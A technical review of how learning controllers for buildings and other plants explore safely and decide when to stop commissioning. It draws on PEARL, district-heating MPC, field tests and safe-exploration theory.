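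Exploration must end after a finite number of rounds. Each round reaches a state where w is at least ε, so after n rounds the squares of these values add up to at least n·ε². But each measurement also reduces the remaining uncertainty, and the sum has an upper bound that grows more slowly than n. If the rounds continued indefinitely, the lower bound would eventually exceed the upper bound, which is impossible.

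By then, w is below ε in every state the cautious plans can reach, and the confident plan also satisfies the cautious constraints. Prediction error can still make the two costs differ by up to L·ε per step, and the surcharge can add another L·ε. Over a planning horizon of H steps, the gap is at most 2·L·ε·H, so the method sets the tolerance ξ to that value. A designer who wants a smaller tolerance also has to reduce ε, which lengthens exploration, because otherwise the proof no longer guarantees that exploration ends.

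### One day of district heating

The simulation covered one day in five-minute steps, and each plan covered the next two hours. Exploration ended at about 4 a.m. The outputs stayed within their limits all day, including a minimum water temperature at the distant customer that rose from 60 to 70 °C between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m.

| Controller | Cost for the day |
|---|---|
| Constant supply temperature of 80 °C | €7,458.89 |
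| MPC that learns with the gap rule | €7,207.62 |
| MPC with full knowledge of the model | €7,199.90 |

The learning controller saved 97% as much as was possible with full knowledge. Exploration and the cautious constraints together added less than €8 to the day's cost.

However, the test conditions were favourable. The controller took its hidden layers from the fully informed model, which Boca de Giuli and colleagues had trained on ten days of simulated data. It had to learn only 14 output weights, each initially set to 30% of its true value. Heat demand was constant. The few hours of exploration therefore do not indicate how long it would take to commission a network from scratch. The test also did not compare the gap rule with stopping after a fixed time, so it shows that the gap rule can work but not how much it saves over a simpler rule.

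Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, point to earlier work's reliance on known internal dynamics, a measurable internal state and a suitable terminal set. Their alternative, for stable linear plants, has no switch from exploration to deployment. At each step, the controller minimises its predicted running cost minus a weight times the information it expects to gain, subject to safety constraints. It needs no informative initial data and constructs its own terminal set, but it requires a prior distribution for the plant's coefficients. The designer must choose the weight instead of a stopping threshold.

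### Switching as soon as the task is safe

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, use a simpler test based only on a cautious plan. One of their simulated robots is a free-flying spacecraft that has to carry a payload of unknown mass and balance past obstacles. It starts in a safe set, where a known controller can hold it, and looks for a plan that would reach the goal safely under every model in its confidence set. If it finds one, it carries out the plan. If not, it makes an exploratory trip that is sure to return to the safe set under all those models, updates its model and tries again.

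They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the robot respects all its constraints for as long as it operates. They do not prove that exploration ends. The robot reaches the goal only if a safe plan eventually becomes available, and if an obstacle blocks the only route, it keeps exploring safely forever. Boca de Giuli and colleagues can guarantee that exploration ends, partly because a safe fallback plan is always available under their rule, which stops exploration when further learning could not improve that plan much.

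The test also doesn't measure how good the plan is, so the robot carries out the first safe plan it finds, even if a little more exploration would have revealed a much better one. This is reasonable for a single delivery but less so for a building controller that will use its model for years.

### Errors in the model's confidence

All the data-driven rules use the model to estimate the remaining uncertainty. If the estimate is too low, exploration ends too early, before the experiments that could have revealed the error are run.

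In their spacecraft tests, Lew and colleagues set a target success rate of 90% and ran 250 randomised trials. With features that a neural network had learned from similar robots, the spacecraft averaged 2.3 exploratory trips and succeeded in 93.2% of trials. They then replaced these features with general-purpose random functions, again adjusting the initial uncertainty to make it realistic. The spacecraft made only one exploratory trip before heading for the goal and succeeded in 59.6% of trials. Lew and colleagues attribute the failures to the random functions being unable to represent the true dynamics, although the uncertainty calculation assumed they could.

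Assuming the wrong noise level can have a similar effect. Suppose exploration in the room with free heating ends when the standard error of b falls to 0.2, which should take 100 steps. If the designer assumes the noise has half its true standard deviation, the calculated standard error reaches 0.2 after only 25 steps, when the chance of an unstable controller is still 9%.

A rule based on expected loss fails in the same way when the real plant is missing from the list. If the installer considers only radiator strengths of 0.8 and 1.4 but the true strength is 3, the calculated loss of the firm setting is zero from the start, so the rule never triggers an experiment that might expose the error. The real loss is 0.87 per step.

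Repeated checking is another source of false confidence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one time fixed in advance. If an engineer checks it after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance that it misses at least once is about 19%. Lew et al. and Boca de Giuli et al. avoid this with wider bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. For Gaussian processes, the theoretical bounds are often too wide to be useful. Lew et al. note that researchers then use narrower ones in their experiments, so the proofs no longer cover the controllers they test.

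Lew and colleagues recommend checking the model's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates on separate data before deployment. This is easier for a robot with many similar predecessors than for a building with no records. In a new building, the designer can set a minimum exploration period based on a deliberately high estimate of the noise, and use a data-driven rule to decide when to stop after that.

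## Whether three hours is enough: the PEARL building study

Jeen, Abate and Cullen gave their controller, PEARL, a three-hour commissioning period, the same length Google's engineers had used on a server floor. PEARL had to learn to run a whole building in that time, using neural networks instead of a linear model. It then ran three simulated buildings for a year, kept them comfortable by the study's measure, and cut emissions by 31% in one of them. However, PEARL also refits its model at the end of each day, so by the end of the year the commissioning period supplies only about one part in 3,000 of its data. The good annual results therefore don't show whether three hours is enough.

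### How PEARL explores and plans

PEARL (Probabilistic Emission-Abating Reinforcement Learning) combines a learned dynamics model with MPC. The model is an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on a different subset of the data. Each network takes the recent sensor readings and a proposed action, and predicts a probability distribution for the next readings. The width of the distribution represents noise, while disagreement among the networks represents uncertainty due to limited data.

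Jeen and Cullen (2022), in *Zero-Shot Building Control*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, give the planner's settings. At each step, the planner does the following:

1. It draws 25 candidate sequences of actions, each 20 steps long.
2. It simulates each sequence ten times, using different networks and drawing each next state at random from the predicted distribution.
3. It scores the sequences, keeps the best tenth and draws new candidates that resemble them.
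4. After five rounds of this, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

After the switch, the score is the average predicted reward. The reward falls with the building's carbon emissions and, much more steeply, with the square of how many degrees any zone is outside the range of 19 to 24 °C.

During the window, the planner instead looks for the sequence whose predicted reward varies most between simulations. This design is simple because the same planner both explores and controls, and only the score changes. It also keeps exploration relevant to the task, since uncertainty about a humidity sensor raises the exploration score only if it affects predicted emissions or comfort.

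Judging from its design, the rule probably has some drawbacks. The comfort penalty is zero inside the range and grows quickly outside it, so the plans with the most variable reward will often be those that might make the building uncomfortable. The variance also includes noise, which no experiment can reduce. At the start, the networks' predictions differ mainly because of their random initial weights, so these differences provide little information about the building.

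Jeen and Cullen used a simpler method, the bounded random walk from the Google trial, and left better exploration to future work.

Either way, three hours may contain very little data, depending on the length of the building's time step. With 15-minute steps, like those in *Very Exciting*, three hours would contain 12 transitions, compared with 360 on the server floor. One of the test buildings has 37 sensor readings and 12 controls, so even a linear model with no memory would need 49 coefficients to predict each reading, more than 12 transitions can determine.

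### A year in three buildings

The buildings were a 13-zone mixed-use facility and a 25-zone office in Athens, and a 27-zone seminar centre in Billund, Denmark. Each simulation began on 1 January and used the real weather and grid carbon intensity for 2017. The learning controllers could change thermostat settings in all three buildings, but could change airflow only in the mixed-use facility.

The existing rule-based controller aimed for 22 °C, moving the thermostat by half a degree whenever the temperature was at least 0.8 °C away. The study also included three other learners that started without prior data. Soft actor-critic and PPO are model-free, so they learn which actions earn high rewards without learning to predict the building's behaviour. MPC-DNN plans with a single neural network, picking the best of a set of random action sequences. The study used an "oracle", trained with soft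 actor-critic for ten simulated years before the test, as a stand-in for the best achievable performance.

The table shows annual emissions in tonnes of CO₂, averaged over three runs, and the share of days when the building's mean temperature was out of range.

| Controller | Mixed-use | Office | Seminar centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68.09 (2.47%) | 8.98 or 9.61 (1.64%) | 19.74 (0%) |
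| PEARL | 46.67 (0.55%) | 10.45 (1.52%) | 20.02 (0%) |
| Soft actor-critic | 48.80 (0%) | 11.87 (6.58%) | 20.37 (29.32%) |
| PPO | 48.80 (48.49%) | 12.14 (31.51%) | 20.01 (51.23%) |
| MPC-DNN | 48.03 (13.42%) | 11.93 (9.86%) | 20.44 (49.13%) |
| Oracle | 45.49 (0%) | 8.08 (2.47%) | 19.75 (0%) |

The rule-based controller's office emissions are 8.98 tonnes in Jeen and Cullen and 9.61 tonnes in the three-author version. PEARL therefore emitted 16% more than the rule-based controller in the office by the first figure, or 9% more by the second. It emitted 1.4% more in the seminar centre and beat the rule-based controller only in the mixed-use facility.

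The three-hour window probably contributed less to that success than it appears to have. Soft actor-critic, which had no model and no commissioning period, cut emissions in the same building by 28% with no days out of range. Part of the saving may come from controlling the air flow, since the rule-based controller adjusted only the thermostats.

PEARL's clearest advantage over the other learners was in comfort. In the seminar centre, soft actor-critic left the temperature out of range on about 107 days of the year and PPO on about 187, while PEARL had no such days.

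In the office, the oracle emitted at least 10% less than the rule-based controller with the same thermostats, though it had a few more days out of range. A better policy was therefore available, and PEARL did not find it. This complicates Jeen and Cullen's suggestion that PEARL did poorly there because simple rules already work well when thermostats are the only controls. In the seminar centre, the oracle and the rule-based controller emitted almost exactly the same amount, so no learner had much to gain. Jeen and Cullen attribute this to the cold climate, where the best policy is to heat for most of the year.

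PEARL's results varied little between runs, but all the runs used the same three buildings and the same year of weather. The small spread shows that the algorithm is consistent, but it is not evidence of how well the algorithm would perform in a fourth building.

The annual results also can't show which kind of exploration is better. One version of the study describes exploration by random walk and the other by seeking variance, yet both report identical emissions and comfort figures for PEARL in all three buildings. Separate sets of runs would be very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so the figures probably come from a single set.

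### What the window contributed

Jeen and colleagues tested commissioning periods from 0 to 72 hours by measuring how well the resulting models predicted the building's behaviour under another controller. Models fitted to random-walk data predicted no better than untrained networks. Models fitted to data from variance-seeking exploration were noticeably better only after 72 hours. By this measure, PEARL had learned almost nothing when commissioning ended, yet it went on to control the buildings well.

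Jeen and Cullen had drawn a more favourable conclusion from a similar test in the mixed-use facility, with random-walk windows of 1 to 72 hours. Longer windows generally gave more accurate models at first, but the models kept learning from daily operation, and by 21 January there was little difference between them. They concluded that the length of the window was a matter of preference, since the only drawback of a short one is somewhat worse initial performance. But their shortest window was an hour, so they had no untrained network for comparison. The models' convergence within three weeks also doesn't show that any of them was good at the start.

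Both tests measured prediction, not emissions or comfort. Several things could explain why PEARL controlled well after such a short commissioning period. The study does not separate them, so the explanations below are inferences.

Daily refitting is the most obvious one. By the end of the first day, the model already had up to 21 hours of data collected after the switch, and after a month the three-hour window made up 0.4% of the data. A planner with a poor model also tends to choose odd actions, which would give the next refit some of the variation that a commissioning period is meant to supply. Refitting can explain good results over a year, but not on the first day, when the controller had only the window's data.

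The accuracy test may also have underrated the models. *Very Exciting* compared neural networks trained on ordinary operation with networks trained on deliberately varied heating. Under an ordinary controller, the first group predicted the temperature an hour ahead with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08 °C, and the second with an error of 0.14 to 0.34 °C. When MPC ran the building, the first group's error rose to between 1.1 and 3.6 °C, while the second group's hardly changed. The models that were less accurate on ordinary data were therefore much better for control. PEARL's test also used another controller's data, so it could have missed knowledge useful to the planner. That would explain a moderately poor score, but it less easily explains a score no better than an untrained network's.

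Replanning probably also helped, because the controller started each plan from fresh measurements. But as in the heated room, replanning could not have corrected errors in the learned model of what the controls do.

The most plausible explanation for the first day's results is that the buildings tolerated poor control. In two of them, PEARL chose only thermostat settings, between 16 and 26 °C, and the building's own equipment worked to reach them. The worst a useless model could do there was choose an unsuitable temperature. The comfort range was five degrees wide, and a building whose temperature drifts out of that range does not diverge as an unstable plant would.

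Jeen and Cullen also tested four versions of PEARL in the mixed-use facility, combining two kinds of network with two kinds of planner. The planner described above scored 24.2% higher on average than one that picks the best of a set of random sequences. Replacing the probabilistic networks with ordinary ones made almost no difference, which surprised them. MPC-DNN's poor results may therefore come mainly from its planner, although it also had no commissioning period.

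A simple experiment would separate these explanations by varying the window from 0 to 72 hours, freezing the model at the switch, and recording emissions and comfort from the first hour onwards. If the three-hour controller still did well, the window would explain its performance. If it did badly with a frozen model but well with daily refitting, the refitting would explain most of its performance. A zero-hour window with refitting would show whether PEARL needs a commissioning period.

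### Comfort averaged over a day

The study's comfort measure makes the first day especially hard to judge. It counts a day as uncomfortable only if the building's temperature, averaged over all zones and all 24 hours, leaves the comfort range. If the controller held the building at 16 °C, the lowest thermostat setting, during its three-hour window and at 21 °C for the other 21 hours, the daily mean would be 20.4 °C and the day would count as comfortable. A building with half its zones at 17 °C and half at 27 °C would also pass, with a mean of 22 °C.

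PEARL's reward penalises short excursions because it accounts for each zone at every step. In the office, PEARL's average penalty was about twice the oracle's. But that figure combines emissions with comfort and covers the whole year, so it doesn't show what happened during the three-hour window. An operator deciding whether to allow experiments in an occupied building would want the highest and lowest temperature in each zone during those three hours.

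### Learning without a separate window

Some controllers skip commissioning and do all their learning while pursuing their goal. Brandi (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control Strategies for Enhancing Energy Management in HVAC Systems*, measured the drawbacks of this in a simulated office in Turin. A chiller could cool the office directly or chill a 10 m³ tank of water for later use. Electricity cost €0.03, €0.165 or €0.30 per kWh depending on the time, so the controller had to learn to chill the tank when power was cheap.

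One controller used soft actor-critic and started with no knowledge of the system. Brandi compared it with MPC, a soft actor-critic controller pretrained in the simulator, and two sets of hand-written rules. All the controllers except the rule-based ones had perfect forecasts.

| Controller | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | €8.16 | €10.26 | €9.24 |
| Learner trained beforehand | €8.28 | €10.50 | €9.60 |
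| Better set of rules | €8.40 | €10.80 | €9.78 |
| First set of rules | €13.10 | €21.90 | €18.90 |
| Learner starting from nothing | €21.24 | €13.10 | €10.14 |

In June, the untrained learner cost 160% more to run than MPC. The gap fell to 28% in July and 10% in August. Brandi gives 21% and 3.6% for those months, but these figures match the comparison with the better rules, not with MPC. June accounted for 78% of the learner's extra cost over the summer.

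The learner's inexperience only cost money, because a safety rule switched to the chiller whenever the tank became too warm to cool the office. Even its June bill was about a quarter of the €86.70 that the same system would have cost without a tank. Brandi considered the first set of rules reasonable when writing them, but by July they cost more than the learner did, and they never improved.

A month of poor performance is much worse than three hours of experiments. However, Brandi's learner had no dynamics model, and model-free methods generally need more data. The comparison therefore shows how much poor performance results from learning from scratch by trial and error, but not how much of it a commissioning period would have prevented. Running PEARL without a commissioning period would be a fairer test.

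### How much data other building models use

Engineers usually ask for weeks of data to fit a building model. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews earlier field studies, nearly all of which used MPC. The studies used simple models that treat a building as a few stores of heat connected by resistances, trained on 5 to 370 days of data. Most used about a month, which agrees with earlier findings that three to five weeks is typically enough for such models.

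The amount of data needed depends on the model. *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods* (2021) compared three types of model using one, two and four weeks of data, repeating the test 100 times with different samples. The neural network predicted poorly with one or two weeks of data but much better with four. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, did fairly well with one week but gained little from more. A linear model with some physics built in had the lowest typical error for each amount of data. This raises doubt about whether PEARL had enough data, since its networks are much more flexible than a linear model and had far less than a week of data at the switch.

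Historical records usually contain little deliberate variation, so these figures do not rule out a shorter window with well-chosen inputs. But excitation cannot make the building respond faster. The air in a room warms within minutes or hours, while heavy walls can take days. To capture both, one of the heating signals in *Very Exciting* combines a fast on-off pattern with a slow one. The fast pattern takes up to 21 hours to complete and the slow one up to four and a half days, so a three-hour window would cover only a small part of either.

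*Very Exciting* avoids the problem by experimenting in other houses. The researchers simulated 64 houses with deliberately varied heating, trained general models on the results, and used them for MPC in 32 other simulated houses for a month. The models received the previous day's readings from each new house but were never trained on its data.

| Controller | Data from the new house | Average cost |
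|---|---|---|
| MPC, network trained on ramped heating | previous day's readings | 607 |
| MPC, linear model | 12 days, refitted daily | 649 |
| Ordinary feedback control | none needed | 964 |
| MPC, best network trained on ordinary operation | previous day's readings | 4,597 |

The cost combines heating and discomfort, and discomfort accounts for most of it in the last row. The network trained on ramped heating beat the linear model in 25 of the 32 houses, and on average its cost was 6.4% lower. So far the tests cover only simulated single-zone houses in Central European winters, with perfect weather forecasts, and the training and test houses came from the same simulator.

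The linear model also did well given only 12 days of data, the first from ordinary operation, with a cost a third lower than that of ordinary feedback control. But when the researchers weighted discomfort a hundred times more heavily, which encourages larger corrections, the linear model's cost exceeded ten million in about a quarter of the houses, compared with about 5,500 for the network. They attribute the difference to oscillations caused by the linear model's less accurate predictions. A model that is good enough for gentle control can still fail when the designer asks for tighter control, so how long commissioning must last depends partly on the goal.

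### A month in an occupied house

There is little evidence from real houses. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) found only four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days. Three of the controllers trained in simulators first, including one that ran for 30 days in a Swiss residential unit and cut energy use by 26% to 32%. The fourth test, in Belgium in 2016, came closest to a commissioning period. Its controller learned in the building for 15 days, and the test itself lasted three.

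Mulayim and colleagues tested a controller in a 1920s house in Indiana from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The controller set the heat pump's thermostat once an hour. Like PEARL, it planned with a learned model and normally refitted that model once a day, but it had no exploration window. Its initial model was fitted to a month of ordinary records, during which the thermostat had mostly stayed at one setting.

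The learning controller used an estimated 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting, after adjustment for the weather. MPC with a fixed model had saved an estimated 18.1% in the same house two years earlier. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.6% to 38.3% and 4.4% to 30.9%. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, at 18.3 °C on average compared with 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C at the constant setting. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the estimated savings to 8% for the learning controller and 11% for MPC.

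Meanwhile, the learned model became physically implausible. The estimated effect of sunshine turned negative, as if the sun cooled the house. Most of the parameters were still changing when the test ended. Mulayim and colleagues suggest two causes. The controller never varied its inputs to gain information, and the heat pump often used more or less power than the controller had planned, because the controller could only adjust the thermostat.

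Daily refitting did not fix the Indiana model, so it may not be a dependable substitute for exploration in PEARL either. But the Indiana controller saved energy even with a wrong model, which supports the idea that heating control through a thermostat can tolerate model errors. The two studies differ in their models and buildings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The MPC system's records were more informative because the occupants had lowered the thermostat each night. These nightly changes served as a small experiment that took no extra effort, and Mulayim and colleagues found them sufficient for fitting the model. An operator who can wait a month may be able to get a usable model this way. In three hours, the same controller would have collected three hourly data points, and the indoor air would have completed slightly less than half of its response to a change in heating, according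 to the MPC model.

A shorter window would also save little labour, because collecting a month of records delays the start but takes little work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would need about four days to install and commission the equipment with either method, plus two days of work on the learning controller or five on MPC.

The monthly averages hide a poor start, and PEARL's annual figures might hide a similar one. The learning controller initially put too little weight on comfort and kept the house quite cold on the first day, when it was updating every two hours. The occupants first complained on the second day. They complained twice more in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time of day.

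## Keeping the plant safe while it is being explored

A controller that experiments needs protection that works in advance, whereas the occupants of the Indiana house could complain only after the house was cold. The simplest protection limits the inputs and how fast they may change, as on Google's server floor. These limits are easy to enforce without a model because the controller chooses its own inputs, but they only indirectly limit the temperatures the operator cares about.

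### Why input limits are not enough

Suppose the heated room's controller may vary the heat by at most half a unit from its steady amount. If it holds the heat at the top of that range, the temperature error climbs toward 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5 degrees. In a better-insulated room, with a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the error climbs toward 10 degrees. The operator therefore can't turn a temperature limit into an input limit without knowing the coefficients that the experiment is meant to find.

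Cautious guesses can replace that knowledge, but they make exploration slower. If the operator knows only that a is at most 0.95 and b at most 1.5, the heat must stay within 0.1 units to keep the error within 3 degrees, even without noise. Random heat of that size takes 25 times as many steps to estimate b as accurately as random heat of 0.5 units.

Limiting how fast the heat can change protects the hardware but can make the temperature swing more widely. If the heat jumps at random between half a unit above and half a unit below its steady amount, successive jumps partly cancel, and the temperature has a standard deviation of 1.15 degrees. If the heat instead follows a slow random walk over the same range, it can stay near one end long enough for the room temperature to follow. The standard deviation can then reach 2.9 degrees, even though the heat is usually closer to its steady amount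 than when it jumps.

In an unstable plant, an input limit can also prevent recovery. If the temperature error grew by 10% per step without control, half a unit of heat could bring the room back only from errors below 5 degrees. An error of 6 degrees would grow to 6.1 at the next step, even with the radiator at full power.

### A safe place to start

Nearly every guarantee about limits on the state starts with something already known to be safe, whether a policy, a stabilising controller, or a region of states in which some simple rule can hold the plant. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) need only one control rule known to be safe, but they say that safe learning cannot begin without it. They also need a way to reset the plant to its starting conditions to repeat experiments. They note that a batch chemical reactor often allows this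 only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

A controller can keep the plant stable and still let it break its safety limits. With noise of variance 1, the room is stable with no control, but its temperature has a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees. If the upper limit is 3 degrees above the target, the temperature exceeds it about 9.5% of the time. Under the old rule u = −0.5·x, this falls to 0.3%. So the old rule may still be the best controller to start the experiments with, even though its logs were useless for fitting a model.

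*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) requires a starting controller that satisfies the constraints with some margin. The margin leaves room for experiments. If the starting controller already ran the plant at the limit of the constraints, any added variation could violate them.

### Starting without one

In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) study the case where the designer has no stabilising controller. The controller must handle an unknown linear plant that it cannot reset or practise on in a simulator. They measure the plant's complexity by 𝓛, the sum of the number of states, the number of inputs times the steps needed to bring the plant to rest, and constants for the cost function, the strength of the dynamics and how hard the plant is to steer. They prove that for every algorithm there is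 a plant on which its regret is at least 2 to the power of a constant times 𝓛, even without noise.

The plant's state can grow at every step, while the controller may need many steps to learn how to stop it. Suppose a plant has 20 state variables, its deviation doubles at each step, and the controller learns to handle only one variable per step. By the time the controller has learned to handle them all, the deviation is about a million times its original size. With growth of 1% per step, it would be only 1.22 times as large. The danger therefore depends on how much the deviation can grow between measurements as well as on the number of state variables.

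Chen and Hazan's algorithm comes close to this bound. It applies large inputs to identify the plant, computes a stabilising controller from the estimates, and waits for the state to shrink back to a normal size before it starts to minimise cost. They call this explore-then-commit. Its start-up cost is at most exponential in 𝓛·log 𝓛, while the lower bound is exponential in 𝓛. Some exponential cost is therefore unavoidable, but its exact size is still open. After start-up, regret grows as √T for quadratic costs.

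Regret from start-up is incurred only once, so it matters less as the horizon lengthens. But if a physical plant deviates a million times more than normal, the equipment is already broken. This result is a worst case, though, and it comes from plants that diverge when left alone. A heated building usually settles by itself, so the designer has a stabilising controller without having to find one.

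*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* avoids the start-up problem by assuming more about the plant. The designer picks a stable reference model, and the controller keeps adjusting its gains to make the plant behave like that model. The unknown part of the dynamics must act through the same channels as the inputs, so that some gain could cancel it exactly. The designer must also know bounds on the unknown parameters, which commonly means knowing whether each input pushes its part of the plant up or down.

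A plant with one state shows why this method needs no deliberate experiments to become stable. Suppose the room's error grows by 10% per step, so a is 1.1, and the controller knows b but not a. After each step it changes its estimate of a by

(prediction error)·x / x²

unless x is very small, in which case it divides by a fixed minimum instead. If noise has shifted the measured temperature by one degree, the new estimate is wrong by 1 when x is 1, but by only 0.1 when x is 10. The further the room drifts, the more accurately the controller learns how to bring it back.

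The controller adds exploratory sine waves only to improve its performance. In simulations, its regret was similar to that of existing methods when those methods had a stabilising controller and could rely on exploration, and much lower when they lacked either one. The stability proof bounds how large the state is likely to become, but the operator cannot choose the bound, so the method can replace a stabilising controller but not one that keeps the plant within set safety limits.

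### What counts as safe

Researchers call methods safe when they offer very different guarantees. The strictest is that the state stays within its limits at every step. No controller can guarantee this if the noise is normally distributed. Even one that cancels the room's whole error at every step is left with the latest disturbance, which exceeds 3 degrees about once in 740 steps. Guarantees for every step therefore assume a known maximum for the noise, as in the work of Prajapat and colleagues.

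Hutchinson and colleagues allow unbounded noise and require only that each limit holds at each step with a chosen probability. The old rule in the room meets a 99% requirement because it exceeds 3 degrees with a probability of only 0.3% at each step, but over a thousand steps it still does so about three times. Similarly, Brogat-Motte and colleagues define the safety level as the lowest probability of being in the safe region at any single time, which can be well above the probability of staying there throughout.

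Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, require only the expected next state to stay within the limits, so a disturbance may carry the plant outside them. If the noise has a known maximum, the designer can tighten the limits by that amount and recover the strict guarantee that the plant stays within the original ones.

The weakest version restricts only an average. Several methods for robots score unsafe behaviour and keep the expected total over a run below a limit. Suppose a building is allowed an average of two degree-hours of underheating per night. A controller that keeps the building warm on 29 nights out of 30 and lets it fall 10 degrees too low for six hours on the other would meet that limit exactly. Such a limit may be adequate for discomfort but not for protecting a pipe that can freeze.

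Most of these guarantees also depend on a second probability, that the true plant is among the models the controller treats as possible. With 99% confidence in this sense, there is a 1% chance that the true plant is not among them, in which case the controller may break the limits repeatedly. This is different from breaking them on one step in a hundred.

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a strict and a probabilistic version of its method. The strict version requires a plan to be safe for every possible parameter and disturbance, while the probabilistic version requires it to be safe for a high enough proportion of values drawn uniformly from the possible ranges. But a real road has one friction coefficient, and if that coefficient is among the few unsafe values, the plan's safety at other values does little to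 protect the car.

### Enlarging what is known to be safe

Given a safe start, most methods follow the same cycle. In the room example, suppose the temperature error must stay within 3 degrees, disturbances never exceed 0.2 degrees per step, and a is known but b is known only to lie between 0.5 and 2. Leaving the radiator at its steady setting is a safe fallback, because if the error is 3 degrees, the next error is at most 2.9 degrees.

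1. **Keep every model that fits the data.** At first this means every b from 0.5 to 2.
2. **Find the actions that are safe under all of them.** From an error of zero, the strongest possible radiator allows at most 1.4 units of extra heat, since 2 × 1.4 + 0.2 is 3.
3. **Choose one on which the models disagree.** For 1.4 units, they predict a rise of anything from 0.7 to 2.8 degrees before noise.
4. **Apply it and discard models.** If the temperature rises by 1.5 degrees, then b must lie between 1.3/1.4 and 1.7/1.4, or 0.93 and 1.21.
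5. **Work out the safe actions again.** The limit from an error of zero is now 2.3 units, so the next experiment can be bolder.

Naveed and colleagues discard models in this way for plants with several unknown parameters. Each measurement gives a set of linear inequalities, and the controller finds the smallest and largest values of each parameter that satisfy them all. These ranges never widen, and they always contain the true values if the noise bound is right.

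If the assumed bound on disturbances is too small, the controller can rule out the true value of b and permit unsafe heating. Suppose b is really 1 and a disturbance of −0.4 degrees, twice the assumed maximum, reduces the rise to 1.0 degree. The controller then calculates that b is at most 0.86 and permits 3.3 units of heat, which would take the room past its limit even with no further disturbance.

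In a plant with many states, the controller has to plan a path to an informative state, but it cannot follow that path exactly because it does not know the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues use the deviations to learn about the dynamics. The controller picks a policy that is safe under every model not yet ruled out and leads to a highly uncertain state under at least one of them. If the plant follows the predicted path, the controller takes its measurement at the uncertain state. If the plant departs from the path by more than small errors and noise could explain, the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the controller has already collected data there.

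They prove three things about repeating this process, all of which hold together with a probability the designer chooses. The plant respects its limits at every step. Exploration ends after at most n rounds, where n is the largest number satisfying

n/(β·γ) ≤ C/ε²

Here ε is the tolerance for an informative measurement, β grows with the width of the error bounds, γ is the most information that n rounds of data can contain, and C is a constant. When exploration ends, the controller can certify essentially every policy that would be safe on the true plant with some margin, provided it can reach that policy through a continuous series of safe policies.

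The proof needs the following assumptions, besides a known maximum for the noise:

- The dynamics are smooth in a precise sense, and the designer knows a bound on their complexity.
- A small change in the state or input causes a proportionately small change in the next state, in the policy's action and in the model's uncertainty.
- The plant starts in a safe set like the one in the district heating method, and the controller can also move between any two states in the set within a fixed time.
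- The uncertainty falls fast enough as data accumulate, which is true for the usual kinds of Gaussian process.

The second and fourth assumptions are mild. The complexity bound is harder to justify, because it cannot be measured directly, and setting it too low makes the error bounds too narrow. Noise also limits the theorem, since the safety margin cannot be smaller than a multiple of the largest disturbance. If the plant can amplify small deviations, the error bounds widen exponentially as the controller plans further ahead.

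The process has the practical advantage of needing no resets. A version that pursues a goal while learning does not have to return to the safe set after each measurement, as long as it always has a certified route back. Each plan for a simulated racing car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to run in real time.

### Safe exploration in experiments

Three related methods keep the expected total cost of each run below a limit, but do not guarantee safety at every step. They learn over many runs, so someone has to return the plant to its starting conditions between runs.

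*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-phase method with a safety condition. For a fixed number of runs, the method explores by choosing, from the policies it can certify as safe, the one whose path is most uncertain. It then optimizes for the task. The researchers tested it on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with ten runs of exploration. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning, whereas a version that used only the average model and an exploration method with no safety condition both did. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower final reward than either alternative achieved.

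In harder tasks, a simulated robot had to steer using camera images, and the model was an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network cannot certify that an action is safe, so As and colleagues first let the robot collect 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without penalising unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the constraints much less than the methods they compared it with. This first stage was in effect an unprotected commissioning period. The researchers have in mind a controlled or supervised setting for it, which is possible in a robotics laboratory but not in an occupied building.

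*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* checks each policy against a set of sampled models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models on the same two tasks and tested three ways of drawing them, with five repetitions of each. Two of these methods never broke a constraint. The third did so only on the cart task, by an average of 0.025, which is consistent with a single repetition in which the cost exceeded its limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. When they required safety only in the average model, the controller broke the constraints on both tasks.

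This method also has no fixed exploration phase. The controller pursues its goal and switches to a more informative policy only when the one it would otherwise choose is too uninformative. On the pendulum, the method reached good performance sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five runs only exploring. A designer who can tolerate some ordinary operation during commissioning may therefore lose little by combining it with exploration.

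*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that already works, such as one trained in an imperfect simulator. Before each action, the controller adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the controller may take an action with a forecast of 3 but not one with a forecast of 5. As the model improves, the forecasts become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

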